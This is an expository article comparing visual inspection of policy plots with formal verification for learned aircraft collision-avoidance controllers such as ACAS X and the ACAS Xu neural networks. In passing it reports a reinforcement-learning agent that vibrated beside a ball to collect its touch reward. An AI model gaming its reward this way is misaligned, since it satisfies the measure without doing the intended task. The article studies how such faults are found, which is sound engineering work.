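# What visual inspection of policy plots catches and misses in learned controllers

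## Collision-avoidance controllers and how a policy plot is made

A policy plot is a coloured picture of an automatic controller's decisions. The controller follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every *state*. A state is the full set of values the controller uses to decide, such as distances, speeds and its own last instruction. Most controllers use too many variables to draw at once, so an engineer holds all but two fixed and colours each point of the remaining plane by the action the policy picks there. The result shows one *slice* of the policy. Engineers have drawn such plots since at least 2010 for the systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision, and researchers now draw similar ones for driving policies. People disagree about how many of a controller's faults can be found by looking at these plots, and most of the evidence comes from aircraft systems.

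Aircraft have several layers of protection from one another. Flight rules put eastbound and westbound traffic at different altitudes, and air traffic controllers then keep aircraft apart. The collision-avoidance system is the last layer, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes it as most active in the final minute before an impending collision. It tracks the other aircraft (the intruder), estimates whether the two will collide, and if so issues an *advisory*, an instruction such as climb, descend or turn left. Unnecessary advisories distract the crew and erode their trust, so designers try to limit them as well as collisions. Their usual safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in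 ten is an actual collision, but the measure lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

### From hand-written rules to a table of costs

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic engineers wrote by hand as a long series of if-then rules. TCAS extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and selects the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required gap is 400 feet. Telling the pilot not to climb leaves too little room, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute leaves enough, so TCAS issues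 that advisory instead of one for 2,500 feet per minute.

In simulation, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by an estimated factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots comply. But its rules are hard to maintain. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, describe rules whose justification nobody could any longer recover, and a correction to one part of the logic that had unexpected effects in others. They proposed that instead of writing rules, engineers should model how aircraft and pilots behave and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer should then work out the best advisory for every situation. That line of work led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

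ACAS X models collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a penalty for each undesirable event. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters, such as the previous advisory, must be a state variable. In ACAS X the transition probabilities allow for random accelerations by the intruder and a random delay in the pilot's response. The penalty is large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

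Dynamic programming solves the problem from the end backwards. At the moment of closest approach there is nothing left to decide, and each state either is a collision or isn't. One step earlier, the computer takes each state and each available action, averages the costs of the possible next states according to their probabilities, and adds any cost of the action itself. The lowest total becomes the cost of that state, and the computation moves back another step. In symbols, the cost J of a state s is

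J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

The *logic table* stores the bracketed quantity for every state and action. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Some papers reverse the sign, call the numbers scores and pick the highest. Because sensors never give the state exactly, ACAS X averages the stored values over several candidate states, weighting each by its probability.

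Regulators now accept ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or current TCAS (called ACAS II in Europe) with version 7.1 logic. It took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. US operating rules already accepted both systems by September 2023, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a Federal Aviation Administration presentation (Maggard, 2023).

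### The state variables, and a table too large to carry

ACAS X has a vertical logic that issues instructions to climb or descend. The versions for unmanned aircraft also have a horizontal logic that issues instructions to turn. Each logic reduces the dimension it cannot control to a single time value. Katz and colleagues list the variables as follows.

| | Vertical logic | Horizontal logic |
|---|---|---|
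| Where the intruder is | relative altitude | range; bearing |
| How the aircraft are moving | own climb rate; intruder's climb rate | relative heading; own speed; intruder's speed |
| The other dimension | time to loss of horizontal separation | time to loss of vertical separation |
| Memory | previous advisory | previous advisory |

Two extra variables greatly enlarge the table, because it needs an entry for every combination of values. The demonstration problem in the 2010 report had five variables and 2.14 million states, and a desktop computer could solve it in seconds. For the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 values of range, 39 of bearing, 39 of relative heading, 12 of each speed and 10 of the time to loss of vertical separation. This gives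 nearly 90 million states in each of five tables, one for each previous advisory.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a smaller table, with 120 million states. For each state, the table held a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. These 600 million numbers took up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had thinned out the original dynamic programming output by a factor of 180. Modern hardware handles 2 gigabytes easily, but certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that a table would have to shrink below about 120 megabytes to fit the old ones.

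Julian and colleagues compressed the table by training a neural network to take in the seven state variables and return five scores close to those in the table, so that an aircraft would need to store only the network's parameters. Ordinary training, which minimises the squared error of the scores, worked badly because the best and second-best advisories often have almost the same score, and a small error swaps them. The network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. They then penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised that of another, and the figure rose to between 90 and 94%. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. But it was fifty times slower than a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the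 time to loss of vertical separation.

Those 45 networks became a standard test case for research on verifying neural networks because, as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out, the design saves memory but comes without a proof that no collision can happen. The networks were research prototypes, and Bak and Tran (2022) call them an early prototype in the title of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. A fault in them does not by itself mean that the certified system has a fault. They are also older than the industry standard for ACAS Xu, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), and Boniol and colleagues describe the operational logic as certified tables.

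Boniol and colleagues compared five of the small networks with their tables, state by state. The networks agreed in 92 to 99% of states where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it called for a turn. That is far below the agreement Julian and colleagues reported, but their figure was for the single large network. The two groups' counts of states also differ so much that they may not have used the same table. If they didn't, some of the disagreement could reflect a change in the design rather than an error of compression.

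### Drawing a slice

The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* (2022) has a collision-avoidance problem small enough to follow by hand, and a companion page, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, gives its full specification. An intruder approaches the controlled aircraft head-on at a constant closing speed. The four state variables are the aircraft's altitude *h* relative to the intruder, its climb rate, the previous action, and the time left until the potential collision. The three actions are no advisory, climb at 5 m/s, and descend at 5 m/s. Each second, the aircraft can change its climb rate by only 1 m/s in response to an advisory, and it also receives a random push of −2, 0 or +2 m/s, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter.

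The penalty is 1 for a collision, defined here as passing within 50 m of the intruder's altitude at time zero, and 0.01 for changing the action. The ratio of the two penalties determines how readily the optimal policy alerts. If no further change follows, a new advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of collision by more than one percentage point.

For example, an aircraft might be in level flight 49.5 m above the intruder, with two seconds left and no advisory so far. In this model, a change of action alters the climb rate after one second and the altitude only after two. With no advisory, the aircraft ends up 47.5, 49.5 or 51.5 m above the intruder. The first two outcomes are collisions, so the expected cost is 0.75. A climb advisory adds a metre to each outcome, so only the lowest is a collision, and the expected cost is 0.25 plus 0.01 for the change of action, or 0.26.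 A descend advisory has an expected cost of 0.76. The optimal action is therefore to climb, and the point for this state is plotted in the colour for "climb".

At 40 m, the optimal action changes to no advisory. None of the three actions can lift the aircraft past 50 m in the time available, so a collision is certain, and a new advisory would only add 0.01 to the total penalty. A correct plot of this problem therefore has a region without advisories where a collision is about to happen.

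The textbook compares the optimal policy with a much simpler one, which issues an advisory whenever the aircraft are within 50 m of each other in altitude and less than 30 seconds from the potential collision. The advisory is to climb if one's own aircraft is higher and to descend otherwise.

A plot of either policy has time to collision on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 40 seconds, and relative altitude on the vertical axis, from −200 to 200 m. The other two variables are fixed, with the climb rate at 0 m/s and the previous action at, say, no advisory. The colour of each point shows which action the policy picks in that state. The simple policy picks by applying its two thresholds, while the optimal policy compares three expected costs, interpolated between the states for which the computer has stored them. Repeating the process with the climb rate at 5 m/s gives a second slice.

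In the first slice, the simple policy is a rectangle 100 m tall and 30 seconds long, with climb in the upper half and descend in the lower half. Nothing about it looks wrong. The optimal policy is also symmetric about the line of equal altitude, as it must be when the aircraft is level and nothing else favours up over down.

The two policies differ in the second slice, which shows an aircraft already climbing at 5 m/s. The optimal policy loses its symmetry, as Kochenderfer and colleagues also found in their plots for climbing and descending aircraft. The simple policy's rectangle stays in place because neither threshold involves the climb rate. An aircraft 100 m below the intruder, climbing at 5 m/s with 20 seconds left, is on course to collide, but it lies outside the rectangle and receives no advisory. Without the random pushes, it enters the rectangle with nine seconds left, 45 m below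 the intruder. The simple policy then issues an advisory to descend, but the aircraft cannot lose its climb rate fast enough and is 36 m below at time zero, which counts as a collision. If it had been advised to descend with 20 seconds left, it would have been 95 m below and descending with ten seconds left. A reader can easily spot this defect by comparing the two slices, but not from the first slice alone.

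Plots of the horizontal logic are made the same way, but with five variables fixed instead of two. Julian and colleagues vary range and bearing and convert them to map coordinates with one's own aircraft at the centre, so the colour of a point shows the advisory the system would issue if the intruder were there. Conventions differ between authors, so the axes are worth checking. The textbook measures the altitude of one's own aircraft relative to the intruder, while the 2010 report measures the intruder's altitude relative to one's own aircraft. As a result, the climb region is at the top of one plot and at the bottom of the other.

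The two main alternatives to inspecting such plots are formal verification and adversarial search. Formal verification either proves that a stated property holds for every input in a region or finds a *counterexample*, an input that breaks it. Its advocates want that guarantee because simulations evaluate only a finite number of encounters and cannot show that a network behaves correctly in all the others, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) argue in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Adversarial search uses optimisation to look for inputs or sequences of events that make a system fail, without proving that none remain. Katz and colleagues describe one form, adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find the most likely ways for an encounter to end in failure.

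## The case for inspection: what policy plots have shown engineers

Unlike formal verification and adversarial search, inspection needs no stated property or definition of failure. This is its main attraction, because people often recognise bad behaviour on sight that they would never have thought to list. *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2015) discusses an agent that was rewarded for touching a ball and ended up vibrating next to it. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule against that in advance. The cause could have been the reward itself, how often it was given, a simulator that made vibrating possible, or an optimiser that had missed a better policy. McGregor and colleagues also interviewed researchers who build such systems, and found that they generally write a program for stepping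 through transitions by hand first, then a visualisation of how the state develops. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues) makes a similar case for learned driving policies, arguing that pictures let domain experts examine what training has produced.

A plot also shows many decisions at once. A horizontal slice of the ACAS Xu table, with 41 ranges and 39 bearings, contains 1,599 of them. Neighbouring points usually have the same advisory, so a misplaced edge or a stray patch of colour is much easier to see in a plot than in a list of numbers.

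A plot also shows where errors lie, which an error rate does not. Suppose a network disagrees with its table in 2% of 120 million states, or 2.4 million states. Those states might all lie along the edges between advisories, where the two best advisories score almost the same and the choice hardly matters, or they might lie directly in front of the aircraft.

How well inspection works in practice is harder to establish. Most published plots appear next to a table of metrics, and engineers seldom report which they looked at first. A plot that led engineers to a fault is much better evidence for inspection than one drawn after they had found the fault in simulation.

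### Two notches that look like faults

Reading a plot takes some expertise. For example, Katz and colleagues show two slices of an optimal vertical policy with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. In both slices, the alerting region has a notch just before the potential collision, where the policy issues no advisory because none would help, as with the aircraft 40 m above the intruder in the textbook's problem. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) plots another three-action controller with a similar no-advisory region and gives the same explanation.

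The optimal policy for a collision-avoidance system does not always alert when a collision is imminent, though an engineer writing rules for the system might well start by requiring it to. A reader who knows the reason can accept this gap in the alerts, but the policy is optimal only for the model used to compute it. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, discusses a published ACAS Xa plot with a similar gap in the last five seconds. That gap depends on how quickly the designers assume a pilot can respond.

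The other notch appears only in the slice for level flight, at the opposite end of the alerting region, where there is still plenty of time. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the policy alerts later than when their altitudes differ somewhat more, although one might expect the most dangerous geometry to produce the earliest alert. Katz and colleagues explain that it is better to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up above the other.

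In the textbook's head-on problem, ignoring the random pushes, a level aircraft at the intruder's altitude needs about 14 seconds to climb or descend out of the collision zone. With 30 seconds left, it can wait for ten. By then, the pushes will have given it a climb or descent rate of about 3.5 m/s on average, most of an advisory's target rate of 5 m/s, and the better direction will usually be obvious. An advisory issued immediately would have had an even chance of being in the opposite direction, and correcting it would have added another penalty of 0.01. An aircraft already well above the intruder has less to gain from waiting, because one direction is already better.

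### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

The 2018 compression study is the fullest record of engineers using plots alongside other measures. Julian and colleagues tried simpler ways to shrink the table before settling on neural networks. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it did hardly better than always guessing the average. Decision trees were more promising. A decision tree tests one variable at a time against a threshold, for example whether the range exceeds a certain distance, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf. The leaf stores the average scores of all the table's states that reach it. A deeper tree has more leaves, so it is more accurate but larger.

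Julian and colleagues plotted the same slice for the original table and for trees of 2.56, 19.4 and 126 megabytes. The deeper trees matched the table better but still had errors. Consistent with the plots, trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states, while the large neural network, at 2.4 megabytes, did so in 2.02%. The study introduces plots and error rates together as two ways to judge a compression, so it is unclear which of them ruled out the trees. The error rate was probably more useful for that decision because it allowed a comparison at every size.

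The large network also differed from the table in places, and looked like a smoothed version of it. These differences did no harm in simulation. Over 1.5 million encounters, the probability of an NMAC was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, and the network alerted and reversed slightly less often. Julian and colleagues attributed this to interpolation, since the table returned the scores of the nearest stored state, whereas the network varied continuously between states. A plot that differs from the reference policy therefore does not necessarily show a fault.

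The network was too slow, so Julian and colleagues tried to speed it up by pruning. They removed the 2% of connections with the smallest weights, retrained the rest, and repeated. Plots of a head-on encounter showed only minor changes with 40% of the connections gone, more significant changes at 60%, and a drastically different policy at 80%. The error rate had doubled by the time 60% were gone, and it kept rising. They judged that the network with 80% removed would probably perform worse, but reported no simulation of it. A simulation was unnecessary because even removing 60% would not have made the network fast enough.

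They then trained the 45 small networks, and this time a plot was misleading. They printed an example slice, which gave no reason to suspect a problem, and wrote that the small networks could approximate the table well. But in 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of an NMAC was 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ with these networks, a quarter higher than the 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, which the team had revised in the meantime.

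Another kind of plot helped explain it. This plot showed the score of a single action, clear of conflict, at every intruder position, rather than the chosen advisory. In the table's version, a dark band stretched away from the aircraft. Far from the intruder, the score was about zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it. The small networks reproduced the band poorly, and a plot of their errors showed large errors throughout the slice.

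The band came from a penalty the designers had added to stop the system from ending an alert too early. It applied to "clear of conflict" whenever an advisory was already in force and the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Most penalties in such a table fade gradually, because dynamic programming passes part of the penalty back to every state from which the penalised one can be reached. This one did not spread, because once the system has chosen "clear of conflict", no advisory is in force and the penalty cannot apply at the next step. The scores therefore had a sharp jump. A neural network is a continuous function, so it has to use much of its limited capacity to reproduce such a jump, which makes it less accurate elsewhere.

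Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data. In flight, the system would instead calculate the predicted miss distance and apply the penalty to the network's output. Networks trained this way fitted the table better, even at close range, and the simulated NMAC probability fell from 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴, which closed three-quarters of the gap to the table. If all 10 million encounters counted equally, that is about 280 fewer NMACs out of about 1,850, too many to be due to chance.

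This is a success for visualisation, but a qualified one for policy plots. The simulation had already shown that something was wrong, and the study does not report whether anyone discovered the cliff by looking at a plot. The plot that displayed the cliff was also a plot of scores. A policy plot shows only which action scores best, so it hides any error that does not change which action that is. Even after the repair, when the policy plots matched well, the simulation still showed too many reversals, which Julian and colleagues traced to adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight.

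In their later work on safety guarantees, Julian and Kochenderfer again showed a table and its network side by side. They noted that the two were similar but had "key differences", then presented a verification method.

### Comparing one controller with another

A slice can also show how two designs differ. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied unmanned aircraft in traffic so dense that several can threaten one another at once. Their baseline controller scored each advisory against every intruder separately and chose the one with the best worst-case score. They then added a correction from a neural network trained in simulations with several intruders. To draw a slice of a four-aircraft encounter, they fixed two of the three intruders and coloured each point by the advisory a controller would issue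 if the third were there.

The correction made the alerting area more compact. In one situation, the baseline advised a weak right turn where a corrected controller gave no advisory. With one of the fixed intruders moved closer, the corrected controller still issued strong advisories. Li and colleagues concluded from the slices that the corrected controllers were less sensitive than the baseline but sensitive enough to remain safe. A slice can show the lower sensitivity, at least for the geometry shown, but they needed simulations to assess safety because it depends on what happens over many encounters.

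In simulations with 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, aircraft with the baseline controller flew routes 3.1 times as long as the direct path, compared with 1.4 times for the better of the two corrected controllers. At 60 take-offs, the baseline had 92 NMACs (approaches within 150 m) per thousand flight hours, the corrected controller had 17, and aircraft with no avoidance system had 86. Each unnecessary turn lengthened the route and exposed the aircraft to more traffic. The slices showed the larger alerting area but did not indicate that it would make the system useless at high densities.

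In a thesis, Van Beek drew policy plots of TCAS II and ACAS Xa without access to either system's logic. Van Beek used CAVEAT, a simulator developed by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre with EUROCONTROL and the company Everis. Each point represents a separate simulated encounter, and its colour shows the first advisory the system issued. A plot took more than 2,000 encounters and about an hour of computing.

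For two level aircraft approaching head-on at 36,000 feet, the TCAS II plot was a rectangle that began 36 seconds before closest approach and extended 700 feet above and below the intruder. These values are close to the documented thresholds of 35 seconds and 700 feet, which gives some reassurance that the method works. The ACAS Xa region was curved and reached slightly further in altitude, but at a vertical separation of 600 feet its alerts began only 27 seconds before closest approach. At 7,500 feet, the TCAS II rectangle shrank to 25 seconds and 600 feet, while the ACAS Xa region still began at 35 seconds but extended only 400 feet from the intruder.

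One of the two notches also appeared in the ACAS Xa plot, as a small indentation near equal altitude about 35 seconds before closest approach. The other notch, just before closest approach, was missing, and ACAS Xa kept issuing advisories until the aircraft met. This differed from the plot published during the system's development. Van Beek suspected that the published plot was drawn directly from the logic rather than from simulated flights, but did not establish the reason for the difference.

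In the thesis, changing the angle between the two aircraft's courses made no difference to either system's plots, but in simulations of whole encounters it significantly affected the probability of an NMAC with TCAS II. The plots show only the first advisory, not what happens later in the encounter.

### Tuning ACAS X

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months in which engineers produced nine versions of the ACAS X logic. The engineers tested each version on millions of encounters from a statistical model and more than 100,000 recorded from real traffic, and compared the results with those of TCAS. They then listed and ranked the deficiencies, worked out which costs were responsible, changed those costs, and computed a new table.

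Policy plots played a part in improving ACAS X, although there is little record of how. Holland and colleagues call them a valuable tool and report that, in some cases where ACAS X was doing worse than TCAS, the plots suggested how to improve it, but they don't identify any of these cases. The pair of plots they print shows an intruder in level flight at 8,000 feet. With 500 feet between the aircraft, TCAS alerts and ACAS X does not. The plots show the over-alerting clearly, but engineers already knew about it from recorded traffic, in which about half of TCAS alerts in US terminal areas occurred when aircraft were passing with a normal 500-foot separation. ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts in such encounters, and Holland and colleagues present the plots as confirming that figure.

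Engineers found the most alarming fault of the period by checking the reversal rate and going through individual encounters. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The engineers raised the penalty for reversals and made it infinite for every reversal after the first. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. A policy plot would have been a poor way to find the problem because it holds the previous advisory fixed, so a reader would have had to follow the aircraft back and forth between slices through ten reversals.

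Human judgement still mattered a great deal. The engineers examined hundreds of encounters by hand. Holland and colleagues explain that once somebody has identified a specific undesirable behaviour, engineers can define it in general terms and have a computer check for it on a large scale. That is a good argument for inspecting behaviour before measuring it, but the engineers mostly looked at the paths of individual encounters.

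### Faults that the eye found first

The best example of a policy plot leading to a discovery is in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022). Cone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single neural network that could order vertical and horizontal manoeuvres together. An optimiser searched for the best costs for alerting, reversing and ending an alert. Training begins from random values, so two networks trained with identical costs can behave differently. The team therefore trained three networks for each set of costs and kept the best.

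For many sets of costs, the three networks differed greatly. Policy plots showed that the region without any manoeuvre varied in size and position from one network to the next. This gave Cone and colleagues the idea of measuring instability by the variance in how often the three networks alerted. They applied the measure to the five best sets of costs and rejected the ones ranked second and third. With one of these, the three networks alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. With the other, one network alerted in 42% and the remaining two in practically all. The original ranking had missed this instability because it counted only the best of the three networks for each set of costs. It isn't clear whether the plots or the simulation results first revealed that the networks differed.

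They also noticed behaviour in the plot of the final policy that nobody had thought to forbid, which is the kind of discovery advocates of inspection say experts can make. The plot looked generally sensible, with an oval alerting region ahead of the aircraft and turns away from the intruder. But when the intruder was 10,000 feet straight ahead, the network's first advisory was to turn right and descend at the same time. At the right-hand edge of the alerting region, it was to turn left and climb. The designers of ACAS X prefer to begin with a manoeuvre in one dimension and add the other only if that fails. The cost function did not discourage combined manoeuvres, and none of the three performance measures (NMACs, alerts and reversals) counted them.

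Cone and colleagues suggested adding a penalty for combined manoeuvres, but did not report trying one. The penalty might not be an improvement, because the tuned network had 61% fewer NMACs than the untuned one, and they thought its greater use of combined manoeuvres was one likely reason.

Sorting the documented catches by kind shows how few of them clearly began with a policy plot.

| Kind of fault | Example | How it came to light |
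|---|---|---|
| Misplaced boundary | Combined manoeuvres ordered too early (Cone and colleagues) | Policy plot |
| Misplaced boundary | Decision trees that departed from the table (Julian and colleagues) | Plots and error rates together |
| Over-alerting | Unstable alert rates under identical costs (Cone and colleagues) | Unclear; plots suggested the measure |
| Over-alerting | Oversensitive baseline in dense traffic (Li and colleagues) | Slices reported first, then measured |
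| Over-alerting | TCAS alerts at 500 feet of separation (Holland and colleagues) | Recorded traffic; plots illustrated it |
| Discontinuity | Cliff in the clear-of-conflict scores (Julian and colleagues) | Simulation showed a deficit; score plots helped explain it |
| Island | Scattered changes after pruning (Julian and colleagues) | Plots and error rates together |
| Asymmetry | No fault reported in these studies | – |

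None of these studies reports finding an isolated island, a patch of one advisory surrounded by another, though one would expect it to be the easiest fault to see. The closest examples are in the pruned networks, where Julian and colleagues call the changes "sporadic and global". They explain that a weight in an early layer can affect every value calculated after it, so removing a connection may alter the policy far from any boundary. Some oddities in a plot come from the plotting rather than the policy. In van Beek's plots for a climbing aircraft, the spacing and overlap of the plotted points gave the regions sawtooth edges and produced two small coves about 33 seconds before closest approach. These coves looked much like the one near equal altitude, which van Beek treated as a feature of the logic.

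Readers can check a plot for level flight for symmetry, because any asymmetry needs a reason. One such reason is the ground. Van Beek found that both systems began to favour climbing below about 1,850 feet. In plots for an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet, the region for "descend" had shrunk to a thin band close to the intruder's altitude. Other surprises remained unexplained. For example, Van Beek expected the region for "climb" to extend further below the intruder as the aircraft's own climb rate increased, since a fast climb takes longer to reverse, but it did not.

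## The case for formal verification: what proofs found in policies whose plots looked right

A policy plot samples the policy at only a finite number of points, even within the slice it shows, so it can miss faults between them. Ruling out a fault in some region requires a method that covers every state there, which is the main argument for formal verification. Unlike visual inspection, such a method requires an exact definition of a fault and a way to check infinitely many states at once.

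The definition of safety has to compare the advisory the system gives with the others it could have given. "No near mid-air collisions" is too simple because some collisions are unavoidable, as the textbook's head-on problem showed, and failing to prevent one of those is not a fault in the controller.

### Where an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues developed such a definition for the vertical logic of ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the work as part of the system's development. In their model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the aircraft using ACAS X does not turn, and the system has exact measurements of all positions and speeds. These assumptions let them reduce any encounter to a side view with one horizontal and one vertical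 dimension.

Suppose ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model requires the aircraft to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches that rate. After that it may climb faster, but not more slowly. If the intruder is level, the lowest path the aircraft can follow is

y(t) = vt + at²/2 until it reaches the advised rate, and

y(t) = ut − (u − v)²/2a from then on,

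where y is the height gained after t seconds, v is the initial climb rate, u is the advised rate and a is the minimum acceleration. Now imagine the NMAC zone as a disc around the aircraft, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below it. An intruder is safe if it stays to the side of this disc or underneath it as the disc moves along the lowest path. In symbols, for every time t,

|r − wt| > 500 or h < y(t) − 100,

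where r is the initial horizontal distance, w is the closing speed and h is the intruder's altitude relative to one's own aircraft. The positions that meet this condition make up the *safe region* for the advisory.

For example, an aircraft starting from level flight climbs about 39 feet while accelerating and then climbs at 25 feet per second, so it needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the intruder is flying level at the same altitude, the advisory is safe when the two aircraft are more than 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally, and unsafe when they are less.

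The condition has to hold at every future time, which makes it awkward to check at billions of points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the edges of the region by hand, as a set of parabolas and straight lines. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that this description is equivalent to the original condition. They also proved that if every advisory meets the condition, no NMAC can occur in the model, however long the encounter lasts. Neither proof depends on the contents of the ACAS X table, so engineers can use the same regions to check each new version.

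The team extended the model to cover pilots who take several seconds to react. During the delay, the aircraft may accelerate vertically in the wrong direction, so the worst-case path for a climb advisory begins with a dip. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe if the system could still issue some safe advisory a second later.

### Comparing the regions with the real table

The first comparison tested run 12 of the ACAS X table, from July 2014, on 4,461,600 head-on states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. The table's advisory failed the condition in 44,306 of them, or about 1% (the paper prints 1.2%). In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to be safe. In the other 32,782, ACAS X could have given a safe advisory but did not.

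For run 13, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values for which the table determines an advisory, apart from one recently added advisory that their model did not cover (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). If pilots took three seconds to react, the table gave an unsafe advisory in 15.2 billion of these states (2.3%) even though a safe one was available. If pilots reacted at once, the figure was 2.4%.

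In one of these states, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 180 feet per second. One's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while the intruder descends at the same rate. If both hold these rates, they cross in altitude well before they meet, and one's own aircraft passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". One's own aircraft levels off after gaining another 155 feet, the intruder keeps descending, and they pass 67 feet apart. The advisory turns a safe encounter into an NMAC unless the system corrects it later.

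The team traced this advisory largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began improving that part of the system. This is good evidence that the method finds real defects, although the ACAS X engineers had independently discovered some of the same problems in simulations.

The 2.3% figure needs two qualifications. First, the proofs cover every state in the model, but the team compared them with the table only at its grid points, all of which it checked. ACAS X interpolates the scores between those points, and Jeannin and colleagues show that an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. Second, many of the failures were probably harmless. In the model, the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a second later. It sometimes waits so as not to disturb the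 crew.

### From safe to safeable

The team dealt with the second problem by defining a *safeable* region. An advisory is safeable if the system can give it now and still prevent an NMAC with a later one. To find the region, they take the highest and lowest positions the aircraft could reach before the next advisory takes effect. They then work out the result of the strongest possible climb from the lowest position after a climb advisory, and the result of the strongest possible descent from the highest. If either follow-up is sure to avoid the intruder, the first advisory is safeable.

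When the team repeated the comparison for run 13 with safeable regions, between 32 million and 899 million states failed, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. That is at most 0.14% of the table. Changing the definition of a fault changed the failure count by a factor of at least 17, even though the advisories in the table were the same.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed another assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by letting the intruder manoeuvre. They treated the encounter as a game between two pilots. An advisory is acceptable if one's own pilot has a winning strategy, a way to choose accelerations that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does. If the aircraft has not yet reached the advised rate, their strategy is to accelerate by the minimum the advisory requires plus the most the intruder could manage.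 This works only if one's own aircraft is more agile than the intruder. Their proofs for safeable regions allow the intruder to change its vertical acceleration but not to turn. They proved safety against a turning intruder only for the case where a single advisory is followed indefinitely.

### How Reluplex checks a network

A computer can check every entry in a table, but it can't check every input to a neural network one by one, because the inputs can be any real numbers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can determine whether a property holds for every input in a region, and tested it on the 45 small ACAS Xu networks.

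These networks consist of layers of units that each add up their weighted inputs and apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To check a property, an engineer specifies a range for each input and a forbidden output. For example, the input ranges might describe a nearby intruder on a collision course, and the forbidden output might be the advisory "clear of conflict". Reluplex then either finds a counterexample, which is an input within those ranges that produces the forbidden output, or proves that none exists.

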